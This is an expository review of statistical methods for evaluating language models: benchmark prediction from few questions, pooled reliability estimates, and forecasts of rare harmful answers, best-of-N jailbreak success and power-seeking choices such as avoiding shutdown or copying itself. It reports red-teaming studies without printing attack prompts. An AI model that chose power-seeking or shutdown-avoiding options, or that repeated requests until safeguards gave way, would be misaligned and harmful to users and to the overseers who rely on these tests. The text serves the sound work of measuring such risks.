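Reliability engineers usually ask how likely a system is to run for a given period without failing. HIP-LLM estimates the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failing. If p is the overall success rate and the tasks are drawn independently from those the model meets in use, the probability that the next m tasks all succeed is pᵐ. Since p is uncertain, the method averages pᵐ over the posterior distribution of p.

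With μ at 80% and ν at 10, the estimated COBOL success rate is 67%. If that were the exact rate, the chance of ten successes in a row would be 1.7%. Averaging over the posterior gives 4.7%, because high success rates, though less probable, contribute most of the long runs without failure. Changing ν from 5 to 50 raises the estimated success rate by about a quarter, but it raises the chance of ten successes in a row from 3.3% to 8.4%.

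In Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' experiments, the four models had an expected success rate of roughly 80% to 87% on the next task. Even a rate of exactly 87% gives only a 25% chance of ten successes in a row, and about one chance in a thousand of 50. HIP-LLM's bands for the chance of a run without failure first widen as the number of tasks grows, then narrow. They narrow because a long run without failure is very unlikely under every prior in the set, even though the success rate itself is no better known.

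### Comparing the methods on simulated data

With simulated data, the true rate is known. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated a model with four subdomains and an overall success rate of 58.6%. When each method had the correct weights, the results from the smaller samples were:

| Method | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flat priors, no pooling | 57.8% | 54.9% to 60.6% |
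| HiBayES | 57.5% | 54.6% to 60.1% |
| HIP-LLM | 57.4% to 58.2% | 54.5% to 61.0% |

All three intervals contain the true rate, and HIP-LLM's is about 18% wider than HiBayES's. The simplest method came slightly closer to the true rate than HiBayES. The differences are too small to rank the methods, and the researchers don't report how often each method's interval would contain the true rate over many repetitions.

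The "small" samples had 100 to 1,000 tests per subdomain, so they provide little evidence about what happens with five tests. With samples ten times larger, two of HIP-LLM's three results can't be correct as printed. A distribution's median always lies inside its central 90% interval, but in one of these results the medians run from 57.8% to 58.0% and the 90% interval begins at 58.3%.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare only the features of HIP-LLM and Miller's method, noting that Miller's intervals use no prior and no explicit weights for the population of use. They don't test Miller's intervals on the simulated data, so the experiment provides no evidence that HIP-LLM's intervals are more accurate.

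### The domain that differs

Pooling relies on the domains resembling one another, and COBOL may be an exception. Models probably have much less public COBOL code to learn from, so a model could be far worse at it. If the model's true success rate on COBOL tasks were 40%, then with μ at 80% and ν at 10, the estimate from five tasks would average 67%. Its typical error would be 28 points, compared with 22 points without pooling.

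Even if the model failed all five COBOL tasks, the estimate would be 53%. A method that also infers ν would then give ν = 5 more weight relative to ν = 50, because the combined results would be five times as probable at 5. But even with ν at 5, the estimate would still be 40%.

This is especially worrying in safety tests. A model might refuse dangerous requests reliably in English and French but not in a language with only five test prompts. Pooling would make that language look safer because the others had gone well. HIP-LLM offers some protection if its range for ν includes almost no pooling, since the pessimistic end of its band then stays close to the small domain's own results. HiBayES users can get similar protection from a wider prior on σ. In either case, readers need the raw count for each domain alongside the pooled estimate. The best remedy is more tests in the small domain. After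 20 successes in 50 COBOL tasks, the estimate with ν at 10 would be 47%, much closer to the true 40%.

### Tasks that affect one another

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict HIP-LLM to tasks that each start in a new session, with no memory of earlier ones, and assume that the judge makes no mistakes. AI agents often don't meet the first condition, because they keep notes, reuse files and build on earlier steps. If ten steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 35% if they are independent and 90% if they always succeed or fail together.

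To study the effect of memory, the researchers asked 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous session and recorded how much text accumulated in the model's context. They then raised the assumed BoolQ success rate from 91.5% to 94% and 94.5%, and found that the bands moved smoothly. This tests what happens if memory changes the average success rate, but it doesn't account for the possibility that one mistake makes the next more likely, which could change the chance of a run without mistakes even if the average stayed the same.

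They suggest treating a whole session as a single trial, which avoids the problem of dependent steps but leaves much less data.

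## A hundred questions in place of a full benchmark

Evaluators who are short of data can also use results from other models instead of other domains. Running one language model through HELM, a large collection of tests, takes over 4,000 hours of processor time or costs more than $10,000, according to figures from HELM's creators cited in *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024). Few developers can afford that for every version of a model. But many earlier models have already answered all the questions in popular benchmarks, and evaluators may be able to use those answers to predict a new model's full score from about a hundred questions.

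MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, has about 14,000 questions. Suppose a new model answers 100 of them, chosen at random, and gets 80 right. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval for its full score is about 72% to 88%.

Papers on benchmark prediction usually report the average error, which is smaller. For a random sample like this one, it is about 3.2 points. A method with an average error of 2 points is therefore better than random sampling, but not by the factor of four that a comparison with the 8 points would suggest.

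The interval relies on the questions having been chosen at random. If someone had picked the 100 questions by hand, then without further assumptions the full score could be anywhere from 0.6% to 99.9%, because the model might fail or pass all the other 13,900. Random selection makes such extremes very unlikely, whatever the model is like. Earlier models' answers can narrow the interval further, but only if the new model resembles them in some way.

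### Representative questions and item response theory

One method groups questions that the earlier models tended to get right or wrong together. The new model then answers one question from each group, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group. If three groups contain 60%, 30% and 10% of the questions, and the model fails only the question from the smallest group, its predicted score is 90%. If it would have answered only half of the 30% group correctly, its true score is at most 85%.

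Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gives each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability. In the version that Maia Polo and colleagues use, the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(β − αθ)),

where θ is the model's ability, β acts as the question's difficulty, and α is how strongly success on the question depends on ability. Ability can have several dimensions, so that a model can be strong in one subject and weak in another.

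The evaluator estimates α and β for every question from the earlier models' answers. The new model then answers about a hundred questions, and the evaluator finds the θ that makes those answers most probable. The formula gives a probability of success on each remaining question, and the evaluator combines these probabilities with the observed answers to predict the score.

For example, suppose α is 1 for every question, and half the questions have a difficulty of 0 and half a difficulty of 2. A model with an ability of 1 will get 73% of the easy questions right and 27% of the hard ones, for a full score of 50%. If a random sample contains 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, the model will average about 55%. Item response theory corrects for the extra easy questions and brings the estimate back to 50%.

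The correction can also make the estimate worse. Suppose a new model gets the usual 73% of easy questions right but, because it was trained differently, 60% of the hard ones. Its score on the full benchmark is 67%. It averages 68% on the same sample, which is nearly correct, but the formula treats this as a sign of higher general ability and predicts 64%.

Maia Polo and colleagues guard against such errors by mixing the prediction with the plain or weighted average of the sampled answers. If b is the typical bias of the predictions and v is the variance of the sample average, the average gets a weight of b²/(b² + v). With a bias of 2 points and a standard error of 4 points, the weight is 20%. They estimate the bias by testing the method on earlier models. If the new model differs more from those models than they differ from each other, the average will get too little weight.

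### Early results

Maia Polo and colleagues tested these methods on four benchmarks. For MMLU they used 395 models, fitting the method to three quarters of them and predicting the scores of the rest. With 100 selected questions, the average error was about 2 points. In one test with 99 models, the error exceeded 4 points for only one, which had an extremely low score. For a model that scores 80%, an estimate from 100 random questions would be off by more than 4 points about a third of the time.

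The results were similar when the newest quarter of the models served as the test set, and only slightly worse for 40 models specialised in fields such as biology or finance. Maia Polo and colleagues still warned that errors could be larger if capabilities rise rapidly, or if models fail simple questions but answer complicated ones. They recommended regularly updating the selected questions with data from newer models.

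In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) attempted the harder task of predicting whether a new model would answer a *particular* unseen question correctly. They trained a classifier on earlier models' results. Its inputs were a numerical summary of the question's text and the model's results on 100 reference questions. One of their two collections covered 37,529 reasoning questions and 14 OpenAI models, and they held back all the GPT-4 versions for the final test.

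When the new questions came from the same mixture of datasets as the training questions, the classifier did about as well as one trained on thousands of the new model's own answers. Reference questions chosen at random worked as well as carefully selected ones. The predictions were worse when the new questions came from a kind of task left out of the training data, such as arithmetic. On some of these tasks, even the classifiers trained on the new model's own answers did poorly, so a lack of data about the new model can't fully explain the worse predictions.

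Pacchiardi and colleagues measured the classifier's performance by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a question the model gets right above one the model gets wrong. A classifier that gives 51% to every question the model gets right and 49% to every question it gets wrong has a perfect AUC, but its probabilities are almost useless as estimates of the success rate. A good AUC therefore doesn't provide an interval for the model's score.

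### When the new model is better than the old ones

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) ran the most thorough test of benchmark prediction so far in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, 18 for language and one for image recognition, using results from more than 80 models on each benchmark. In the main experiments, each new model answered only 50 questions.

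In the first test, the new models were a random sample, so they resembled the earlier ones. The mean score on 50 random questions differed from the full score by 4.8 points on average. A regression fitted to the earlier models' results, which weights each of the same questions to predict the full score, reduced the error to 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the tinyBenchmarks method. Trying 10,000 random sets of questions and keeping the best reduced it only to 2.7 points, so most of the improvement came from the regression rather than the choice of questions.

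They then used the worst half of the models as the earlier ones and the best 30% as the new ones. This is closer to the situation of a developer with a model that beats its predecessors. The table shows the average error in percentage points:

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Better models, 50 questions | Better models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
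| Average of random questions | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| tinyBenchmarks method | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For better models, the regression's error was about three times that of the plain average with 50 questions and more than five times with 200. Extra questions barely helped the regression because most of its error was bias. It had learned how answers relate to scores among weak models, and that relationship didn't hold for strong ones. The tinyBenchmarks method did much better than the regression but was no longer more accurate than the plain average.

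The last method in the table, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), comes from statistical work on missing data. For each new model, it fits a regression that predicts the model's result on a question from the earlier models' results on the same question. It then uses the predictions only to correct the sample average:

estimate = sample average + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for untested questions − average prediction for tested questions),

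where n is the number of tested questions and N the size of the benchmark. Suppose the model gets 80% of its sample right, and the average prediction is 80% for the tested questions and 76% for the untested ones. The sample was probably too easy, so on a large benchmark the estimate falls to about 76%. If the predictions are worthless, the correction is mostly noise around zero and shrinks as the sample grows, so the estimate still approaches the true score.

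AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks even when the new models were better, but the improvement was modest. With 50 questions, it reduced the error by an average of 30% for similar models and 13% for better ones. Random sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the plain average would need roughly twice as many questions to match AIPW for similar models and a third more for better ones.

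Zhang and colleagues also claim that the plain average beats every other method if it uses twice as many questions. Their figures support this for better models but not for similar ones, where the average of 100 random questions was off by 3.3 points and the regression with 50 questions was off by 2.9.

A new model can also differ from earlier ones without being better. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity by how often two models are right or wrong on the same questions, beyond what chance would produce. Two models that each score 80% would agree on 68% of questions by chance. If they agree on 84%, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, their similarity is 0.5. Nearly every method that used earlier models, including AIPW, had larger errors when the new model was less similar to them. The error of the plain average showed no such pattern.

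### Newer methods

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) accept that accurate predictions come mostly from the regression, and they try to improve it. Their version can also use pairs of questions, since getting both right may mean more than the two answers do separately. They choose questions that are informative about the full score but overlap little with each other.

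With results from 30 or 50 earlier models, this method generally gave smaller errors and better rankings than the others on right-or-wrong benchmarks. With only 15, there was too little data to identify the informative questions, and the tinyBenchmarks method had smaller errors. The new method's predictions were also too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao therefore advise against using it on models much better or worse than the earlier ones, because such models might pass or fail every selected question. In their test on stronger models, an approach like AIPW did best.

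They also left out whole families of models and predicted their scores. Their method's lead shrank but mostly remained. In these tests, at least, predictions suffered less when a new model came from an unfamiliar family than when it was more capable than the earlier models. Their intended use is also less demanding than the one Zhang and colleagues criticise. A developer who tests dozens of versions during training, or runs small experiments with ordinary models, often has good reason to expect results within the range already seen.

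*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) compares the content of models' answers, so it can use earlier models that did not answer the same questions as the new one. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts scores across 133 benchmarks and estimates the reliability of each prediction, partly from how much different predictors disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but predictors that learned from the same earlier models may all agree and be wrong.

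### Placing a model among six others

An evaluator may only need to know which familiar models a new one falls between. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Xiao, Su and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, uses six OpenAI models as reference points, or anchors. Each anchor answered 50 questions ten times. The weakest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, got 14% right and the strongest, o1, got 82%. The six anchors divide the scale into seven intervals, including one below the weakest and one above the strongest.

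Before the new model answers any questions, the method applies maximum entropy by using a flat prior over the scale. Each interval's prior probability equals its width, so the model has a 14% chance of being worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo and an 18% chance of being better than o1. For a model between two anchors, the method assumes that its chance of answering a question correctly is the average of theirs. If one anchor gets a question right 20% of the time and the next 60%, a model between them has a 40% chance. The method multiplies these probabilities across questions and combines them with the prior to get a posterior for the seven intervals.

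Xiao and colleagues tested five models this way. With all 50 questions, the method placed DeepSeek-R1 between o3-mini-high and o1. With 20 questions, the most likely interval for each model still had a probability of at least 65%. With ten or fewer, the highest probability fell below 50%.

The method uses more information than a count of correct answers does. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B both got 65% of the 20 questions right, but the method separated them because they got different questions right. Five models are far too few to check how often such placements are right, so it remains unclear whether the method's 65% is accurate.

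There are also reasons to expect overconfidence. If an anchor fails a question all ten times, the method sets its success rate to 1%. If two neighbouring anchors both do this and the new model answers correctly, that answer counts 50 to 1 against the interval between them, relative to an interval where the chance of success is 50%. But ten failures in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%, by the exact 95% bound. If the true rate were 10%, the same answer should count only 5 to 1.

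The seven probabilities also add up to 100% even if the new model resembles none of the anchors. A model that is excellent at chemistry and poor at logic puzzles still gets a most likely interval, perhaps with high confidence, although no single position describes it well. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of models may not fit the assumed order and that related questions would violate their assumption of independence.

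### The price of a narrower interval

These methods give a narrower interval by assuming that the new model behaves like the old ones. That assumption is often worth making for the next checkpoint of a familiar model. It is least certain for the newest and most capable models, whose scores people most want to know. An average error of 2 points among past models is weak evidence of the likely error for a new model that isn't typical of them.

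If the assumption fails, 100 randomly chosen questions still give a valid ordinary interval of plus or minus 8 points, whereas a hand-picked set has no such interval. The evaluator can also add an AIPW correction to the random sample and keep the guarantee that more questions will bring the estimate closer to the truth. For a model that may be unlike its predecessors, it is safer to use more random questions. About 400 would halve the margin to 4 points and still skip 97% of the benchmark.

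## Forecasting 90,000 queries from 900

If a single answer could do serious damage, a developer needs to know about the worst query a model will receive after release, as well as the model's average score. Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, Mila and UC Berkeley tried to forecast how bad that query would be. In their main example, the model receives a hundred times as many queries in deployment as in testing.

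The forecast starts from each query's elicitation probability, its chance of producing the behaviour. Suppose a model answers 900 queries once each and every answer is harmless. Counting harmful answers treats the queries alike, even though one might produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts and another once in a billion. The spread of these probabilities is evidence about untried queries.

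### What minimal assumptions give

If the 900 test queries and the 90,000 deployment queries are independent draws from the same distribution, they are exchangeable, meaning that only chance determines which ones end up in the test. The query with the highest elicitation probability is then equally likely to be any of the 90,900, so the chance that it is among the deployment queries is 90,000/90,900, or 99%.

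By the same reasoning, there is a roughly 90% chance that between 5 and 300 of the unseen queries are worse than the worst one tested. This is because the chance that the five worst queries are all unseen is about 95%, and the chance that the 300 worst are all unseen is about 5%. The result holds for any model and any behaviour, provided no two queries are equally bad.

We still don't know how much worse the worst unseen queries are. If the worst tested query has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the worst unseen one could be at 0.11% or at 100%. A developer might accept the first and cancel the release over the second. Measuring the 900 queries more precisely wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about queries we didn't test. To estimate how much worse those could be, we have to assume something about the shape of the distribution beyond its highest observed values.

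### Extending the line

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which is −1.93 for a probability of 0.1%, 0.37 for 50% and 2.25 for 90%. The score rises without limit as p approaches 100%, so a forecast in scores always converts back to a probability below 100%. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line by least squares:

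ln(share of queries with a higher score) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, −(ln n + b)/a, which they use as the forecast for the worst of n queries.

For example, suppose the fitted line puts the one-in-90 query at 0.01% and the one-in-900 query at 0.1%. Their scores are −2.22 and −1.93, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.29 to the score. Two more tenfold increases give the one-in-90,000 query a score of −1.36, which is a probability of 2.1%. A shortcut is to write the starting probabilities as 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, notice that the exponent shrinks by a quarter, and shrink it by another quarter at each further step, from −3 to −2.25 to −1.69.

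The choice of scale matters a great deal. One could draw a straight line through the same two points using the logarithm of the probability, or the probability itself:

| Scale for the line | 1 in 90 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(−ln p) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.56% | 2.1% |
| ln p | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| p | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.19% | 0.28% |

We can't use maximum entropy to choose between the lines. If all we know about the scores above some threshold is how far they exceed it on average, the maximum-entropy distribution for the excess is exponential, and an exponential tail produces this kind of straight line. But the same argument works almost as well for ln p or for p, so it supports all three rows of the table. Maximum entropy had a similar weakness with the harm scores, where splitting a category changed the answer.

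Jones and colleagues defend their scale by analogy with the training of language models. A model's average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct text) falls roughly as a power of the amount of training. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so −ln p for the worst query might fall as a power of the number of queries, which would give a straight line on their scale. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but it does not prove that the method works.

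### What extreme value theory guarantees

Extreme value theory studies the largest of many random draws, and hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is that if the maximum of n independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as n grows, that distribution must be of the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull type. The Gumbel type has an exponential tail, the Fréchet type has a heavier tail, and the Weibull type has a fixed upper limit.

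The straight line is correct far enough out in the tail if the scores belong to the Gumbel type with a stable exponential slope. The theorem doesn't establish whether they do, or whether the ten highest of 900 scores are far enough out for the pattern to have appeared.

The forecast of 2.1% could be too high or too low, as two hypothetical cases show. If something in the model's training kept every query's elicitation probability below 1%, the line would pass that ceiling before it reached 90,000 queries, and the ten points might not reveal it. Or suppose one query in 10,000 contains a phrase that always defeats the model's safeguards. A test of 900 queries has a 91% chance of containing no such query, but a deployment of 90,000 would contain about nine, so the true worst case would be 100%.

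Only experiments can show how often real models behave like this.

### How accurate the misuse forecasts were

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries about each, all intended to draw out harmful information. The researchers repeatedly split the queries into a test set of 100 to 1,000 and a deployment set of 10,000 to 90,000, then made a forecast from the test set and compared it with the results on the deployment set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models Anthropic built them from.

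They compared their method with a simpler one, the log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test instead of a line to the top ten. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low. For the worst query, the average error was 1.7 with the straight line and 2.4 with the log-normal fit, so the forecasts were typically off by factors of about 50 and 250.

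Those factors are large for a successful method, but the errors were very uneven. The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts of 90,000 queries from 900. If the 72% covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average error was always below 2 percentage points.

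Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the straight line's average error from 2.0 to 1.3, but reduced the log-normal fit's error by less than 0.1. With only 100 test queries and a deployment of 10,000, the log-normal fit was slightly better. The top ten of 100 queries are the top tenth of the distribution, which is probably not far enough out for the tail pattern to hold.

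For safety, the direction of the errors matters as well as their size. The straight line underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%. The forecast is the value that one query in n exceeds, and even if that value were known exactly, the worst of n queries would exceed it 63% of the time. Jones and colleagues instead say that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time. The straight line's 34% is below both figures, which suggests that it tends to overestimate, the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

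Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, using thresholds from 10% to 90%, in cases where almost no test queries did. The average error was 0.8 for the straight line and 3.7 for the log-normal fit, a far wider gap than for the worst query. A small error in estimating how high the tail reaches can cause a very large error in estimating how many queries exceed a fixed threshold. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets halved the straight line's error, so much of this error came from which queries a particular test happened to contain, and a developer with one test set can't remove that part.

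They also forecast aggregate risk, the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment shows the behaviour if the model answers each query once. It equals

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities of the n queries. This can be high even if no query is individually dangerous. With 90,000 queries at one in 100,000 each, it is 59%. From tests of 1,000 queries, the average error was 1.3 for the straight line and 2.5 for the log-normal fit, in deployments of up to 500,000 queries.

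### Proxies for a harmful answer

Most of these results use a proxy for the elicitation probability. To measure that probability directly, an evaluator has to sample many answers to the same query and judge each one. Jones and colleagues usually calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. For the threshold forecasts, they used the probability of a key word within that sentence. A model can give the same information in many other words, so the probability of one sentence may be far below the probability of a harmful answer, and the two may not grow at the same rate.

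A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku measured something closer to the real quantity. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each query, or 500 if harmful answers were very rare, and counted those that contained the key word. They used 10,000 queries per setting and forecast deployments of 1,000 to 10,000 queries. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest value in the test as the forecast gave an average error of 0.47, a factor of three.

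In some cases, the worst test query was below 50% and the worst deployment query was above it. The forecast correctly exceeded 50% in three quarters of these cases, which is encouraging because a conventional test would have missed the change. But the worst deployment query exceeded 50% in all of them, so this figure doesn't measure how often the method would raise a false alarm. The forecasts also extrapolated less far than those in the main experiments, and many of the probabilities were much larger, which limits how big an error can be when measured in powers of ten.

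### Power-seeking answers and the choice of a red-teamer

Another experiment used benign queries. Companies adapt a model to their products with a system prompt, a standing instruction about its role and manner. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 of these for fields such as sales, medicine and education. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 107 multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Here the elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks the misaligned option under a given system prompt.

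For the worst system prompt on each question, the average error was 5 percentage points with the straight line and 12 with the log-normal fit. The errors were closer, at 14 and 18 points, for the forecasts that matter most, where no prompt in the test had pushed the model above 50%. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into a single measure, the two methods did about equally well. The straight line was much better at forecasting the share of prompts that would push the model above 50%, with an average error of 1.05 powers of ten against 4.1 for the log-normal fit.

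This suggests that the pattern in the tail isn't limited to hostile queries or to the probability of a fixed sentence. The researchers acknowledge, though, that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in open-ended work.

They also used the forecasts to plan red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Suppose a red-teamer can either have a cheap model write 50,000 queries or have a better, more expensive one write 5,000. Forecasting the worst query for each option should show which option is better. Across 223 such choices, the forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. If the choices were independent, the standard error of the 63% would be about 3 points. But the choices share many queries, so the true uncertainty is larger and the advantage over 54%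 is not very certain. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

### How far the line can reach

Only ten points determine the line, so one unusual query can tilt it. If the tail is exponential, even the most efficient estimate of its slope from the ten highest scores has a standard error of about a third of the slope. In the worked example, holding the one-in-900 query at 0.1% and changing the slope by a third in either direction moves the forecast for 90,000 queries from 2.1% to 0.9% or 4%. This range covers only the error in the slope, not the chance that the tail isn't straight. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements they would like to see.

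Forecasting for billions of queries would be harder than they suggest. They describe it as needing only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but the ten points in the example span just one factor of ten, from one in 90 to one in 900. The line would have to stay straight for another six and a half factors of ten to reach the 2.6 billion messages that ChatGPT received daily in mid-2025. The forecast would then be 34%, and changing the slope by up to a third would give anything from 14% to 56%. Nobody has tested such a forecast, because that would require generating and checking billions of queries.

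The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which is doubtful when attackers adjust their queries to the model's replies. Even the exchangeability argument, with its weak assumptions, fails in that case.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, addressed the problem of proxies with a cheaper way of measuring real elicitation probabilities, and they made forecasts without fitting a line. They took 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, measured 30% of them and used the results to forecast the rest. If F is the share of tested queries with an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds the threshold is

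1 − Fⁿ.

The forecasts matched the remaining queries well, but the task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves. The test included 30% of the queries, so it had a 30% chance of including the worst one, and the random split could put rewordings of the same request on both sides. For any threshold above the highest tested value, F is 1 and the forecast is zero, however large n is. With 900 tested queries and 90,000 new ones, the worst query will almost always lie above that value, so forecasting it requires some assumption about the tail.

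Another option is to direct more queries at the tail. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those with the most severe results, generate variations on them, and discard any variation less severe than the current cut-off. They then raise the cut-off and repeat. If two rounds each keep the worst tenth and 30 of 100 prompts in the next batch reach the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models produce extremely long answers.

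This method uses observations from the tail instead of an assumption about its shape, but it needs a distribution of prompts that a computer can vary in small steps. Eshra and colleagues built an artificial one by converting random numbers into strings of words, and they warn that their results are not estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. Jones and colleagues can forecast from any sample of queries, including real ones, but they have to assume that the line they fitted still holds beyond that sample.

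### Many attempts at the same request

Risk also grows when someone repeats a request that has already failed. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 100 attempts at each harmful request to forecast the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. They tested 159 requests under 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge, and made 10,000 attempts at each request in every combination to establish the true figures.

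Feng and colleagues assume that θ, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies across requests according to a beta distribution, Beta(α, β). Averaging (1 − θ)ᴺ, the chance of N failures in a row, over that distribution, they show that the share of requests still unbroken after many attempts falls in proportion to N^(−α). If S is the share broken after n attempts, the forecast for N attempts is

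1 − (1 − S)(n/N)^α.

Suppose 70% of requests have succeeded at least once after 100 attempts, and the pattern of successes gives an α of 0.4. After 1,000 attempts, the share that has never succeeded should fall from 30% to 12%, so the forecast success rate is 88%. A simpler method uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate. This gives every request with no successes in 100 attempts a rate of zero, so the forecast stays at about 70%.

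The beta method's forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. The beta method's largest error was 6 points, and nine of its 12 forecasts were too low. The beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two, though the forecasts for those two were still within 2.3 points of the true values.

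These errors are far smaller than those of Jones and colleagues, but the task is much easier. The forecast goes only ten times beyond the data, stays with the same 159 requests, and predicts an average over them, so no single unseen query can make it badly wrong. The worst-query forecast depends on the few queries most likely to succeed, while the forecast for repeated attempts depends on how many requests have a success probability close to zero.

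That end is hard to observe, because a hundred failures in a row barely distinguish a request that can never succeed from one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. A beta distribution implies that every request eventually succeeds, but Feng and colleagues note that some may be unbreakable, in which case the total levels off below 100%. If 20% of the requests in the example were unbreakable, the share that succeed could never exceed 80%, and the forecast of 88% would be too high.

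In simulations with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. After a small number of attempts per request, adding a new request improves the estimate more than repeating an old one, as in Miller's formula for ordinary evaluations.

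## The same request sampled ten thousand times

An evaluator usually learns more from new requests than from repeated ones, but has to repeat a request to measure how often it gets a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, 10,000 times each, without any of the tricks that attackers use to get round safeguards. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and answers that scored at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

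For comparison, they also took one answer to each request by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
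| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

### What one answer per prompt measures

The rise from 1.6% to 74% doesn't mean Llama-3.1-8B is 46 times as harmful as it appeared in the short test. Suppose, with invented rates, that five of the 313 requests always get a harmful answer, 226 get one once in a thousand attempts, and the rest never do. Sampling one answer to each request would give about five harmful answers, or 1.7%. With 10,000 answers to each, 231 requests, or 74%, would almost certainly get at least one harmful answer. The average elicitation probability is 1.7% in both cases.

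Sampling one answer per prompt gives a fair estimate of the average rate of harmful answers, but it can't show how that rate varies between prompts. The average is enough if each user asks a different question once, but the variation matters when someone can repeat a request until it works. If a prompt has a one in a thousand chance of producing a harmful answer each time, the chance of getting at least one is about 10% in 100 attempts and 63% in 1,000.

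Greedy decoding doesn't reliably show even a model's average behaviour, because it removes the randomness most users encounter. A request that gets a harmful answer 30% of the time when sampled may never get one from greedy decoding. Kher and colleagues compared greedy decoding with repeated sampling on GAIA, the benchmark of practical tasks, with a web-searching agent. A single greedy run answered 63% of 27 questions correctly, while the sampled runs averaged 54%. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the greedy run failed four of 15 tasks, but the agent completed two of those four in at least ten of 15 sampled attempts each.

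Counting requests with at least one harmful answer also makes the result very sensitive to the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests that got only harmless answers would have at least one false alarm after 10,000 answers. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge was better than this, since even if every Olmo answer it flagged were a false alarm, its error rate would be only about one in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms would affect about 18% of requests for the other models too, far below Llama's 74%. But the judge may make more mistakes with models whose refusals contain more information. Some answers that counted as harmful were also fairly mild. One that scored 0.75 warned that fake passports are illegal before offering general steps for making one.

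### Three clean answers

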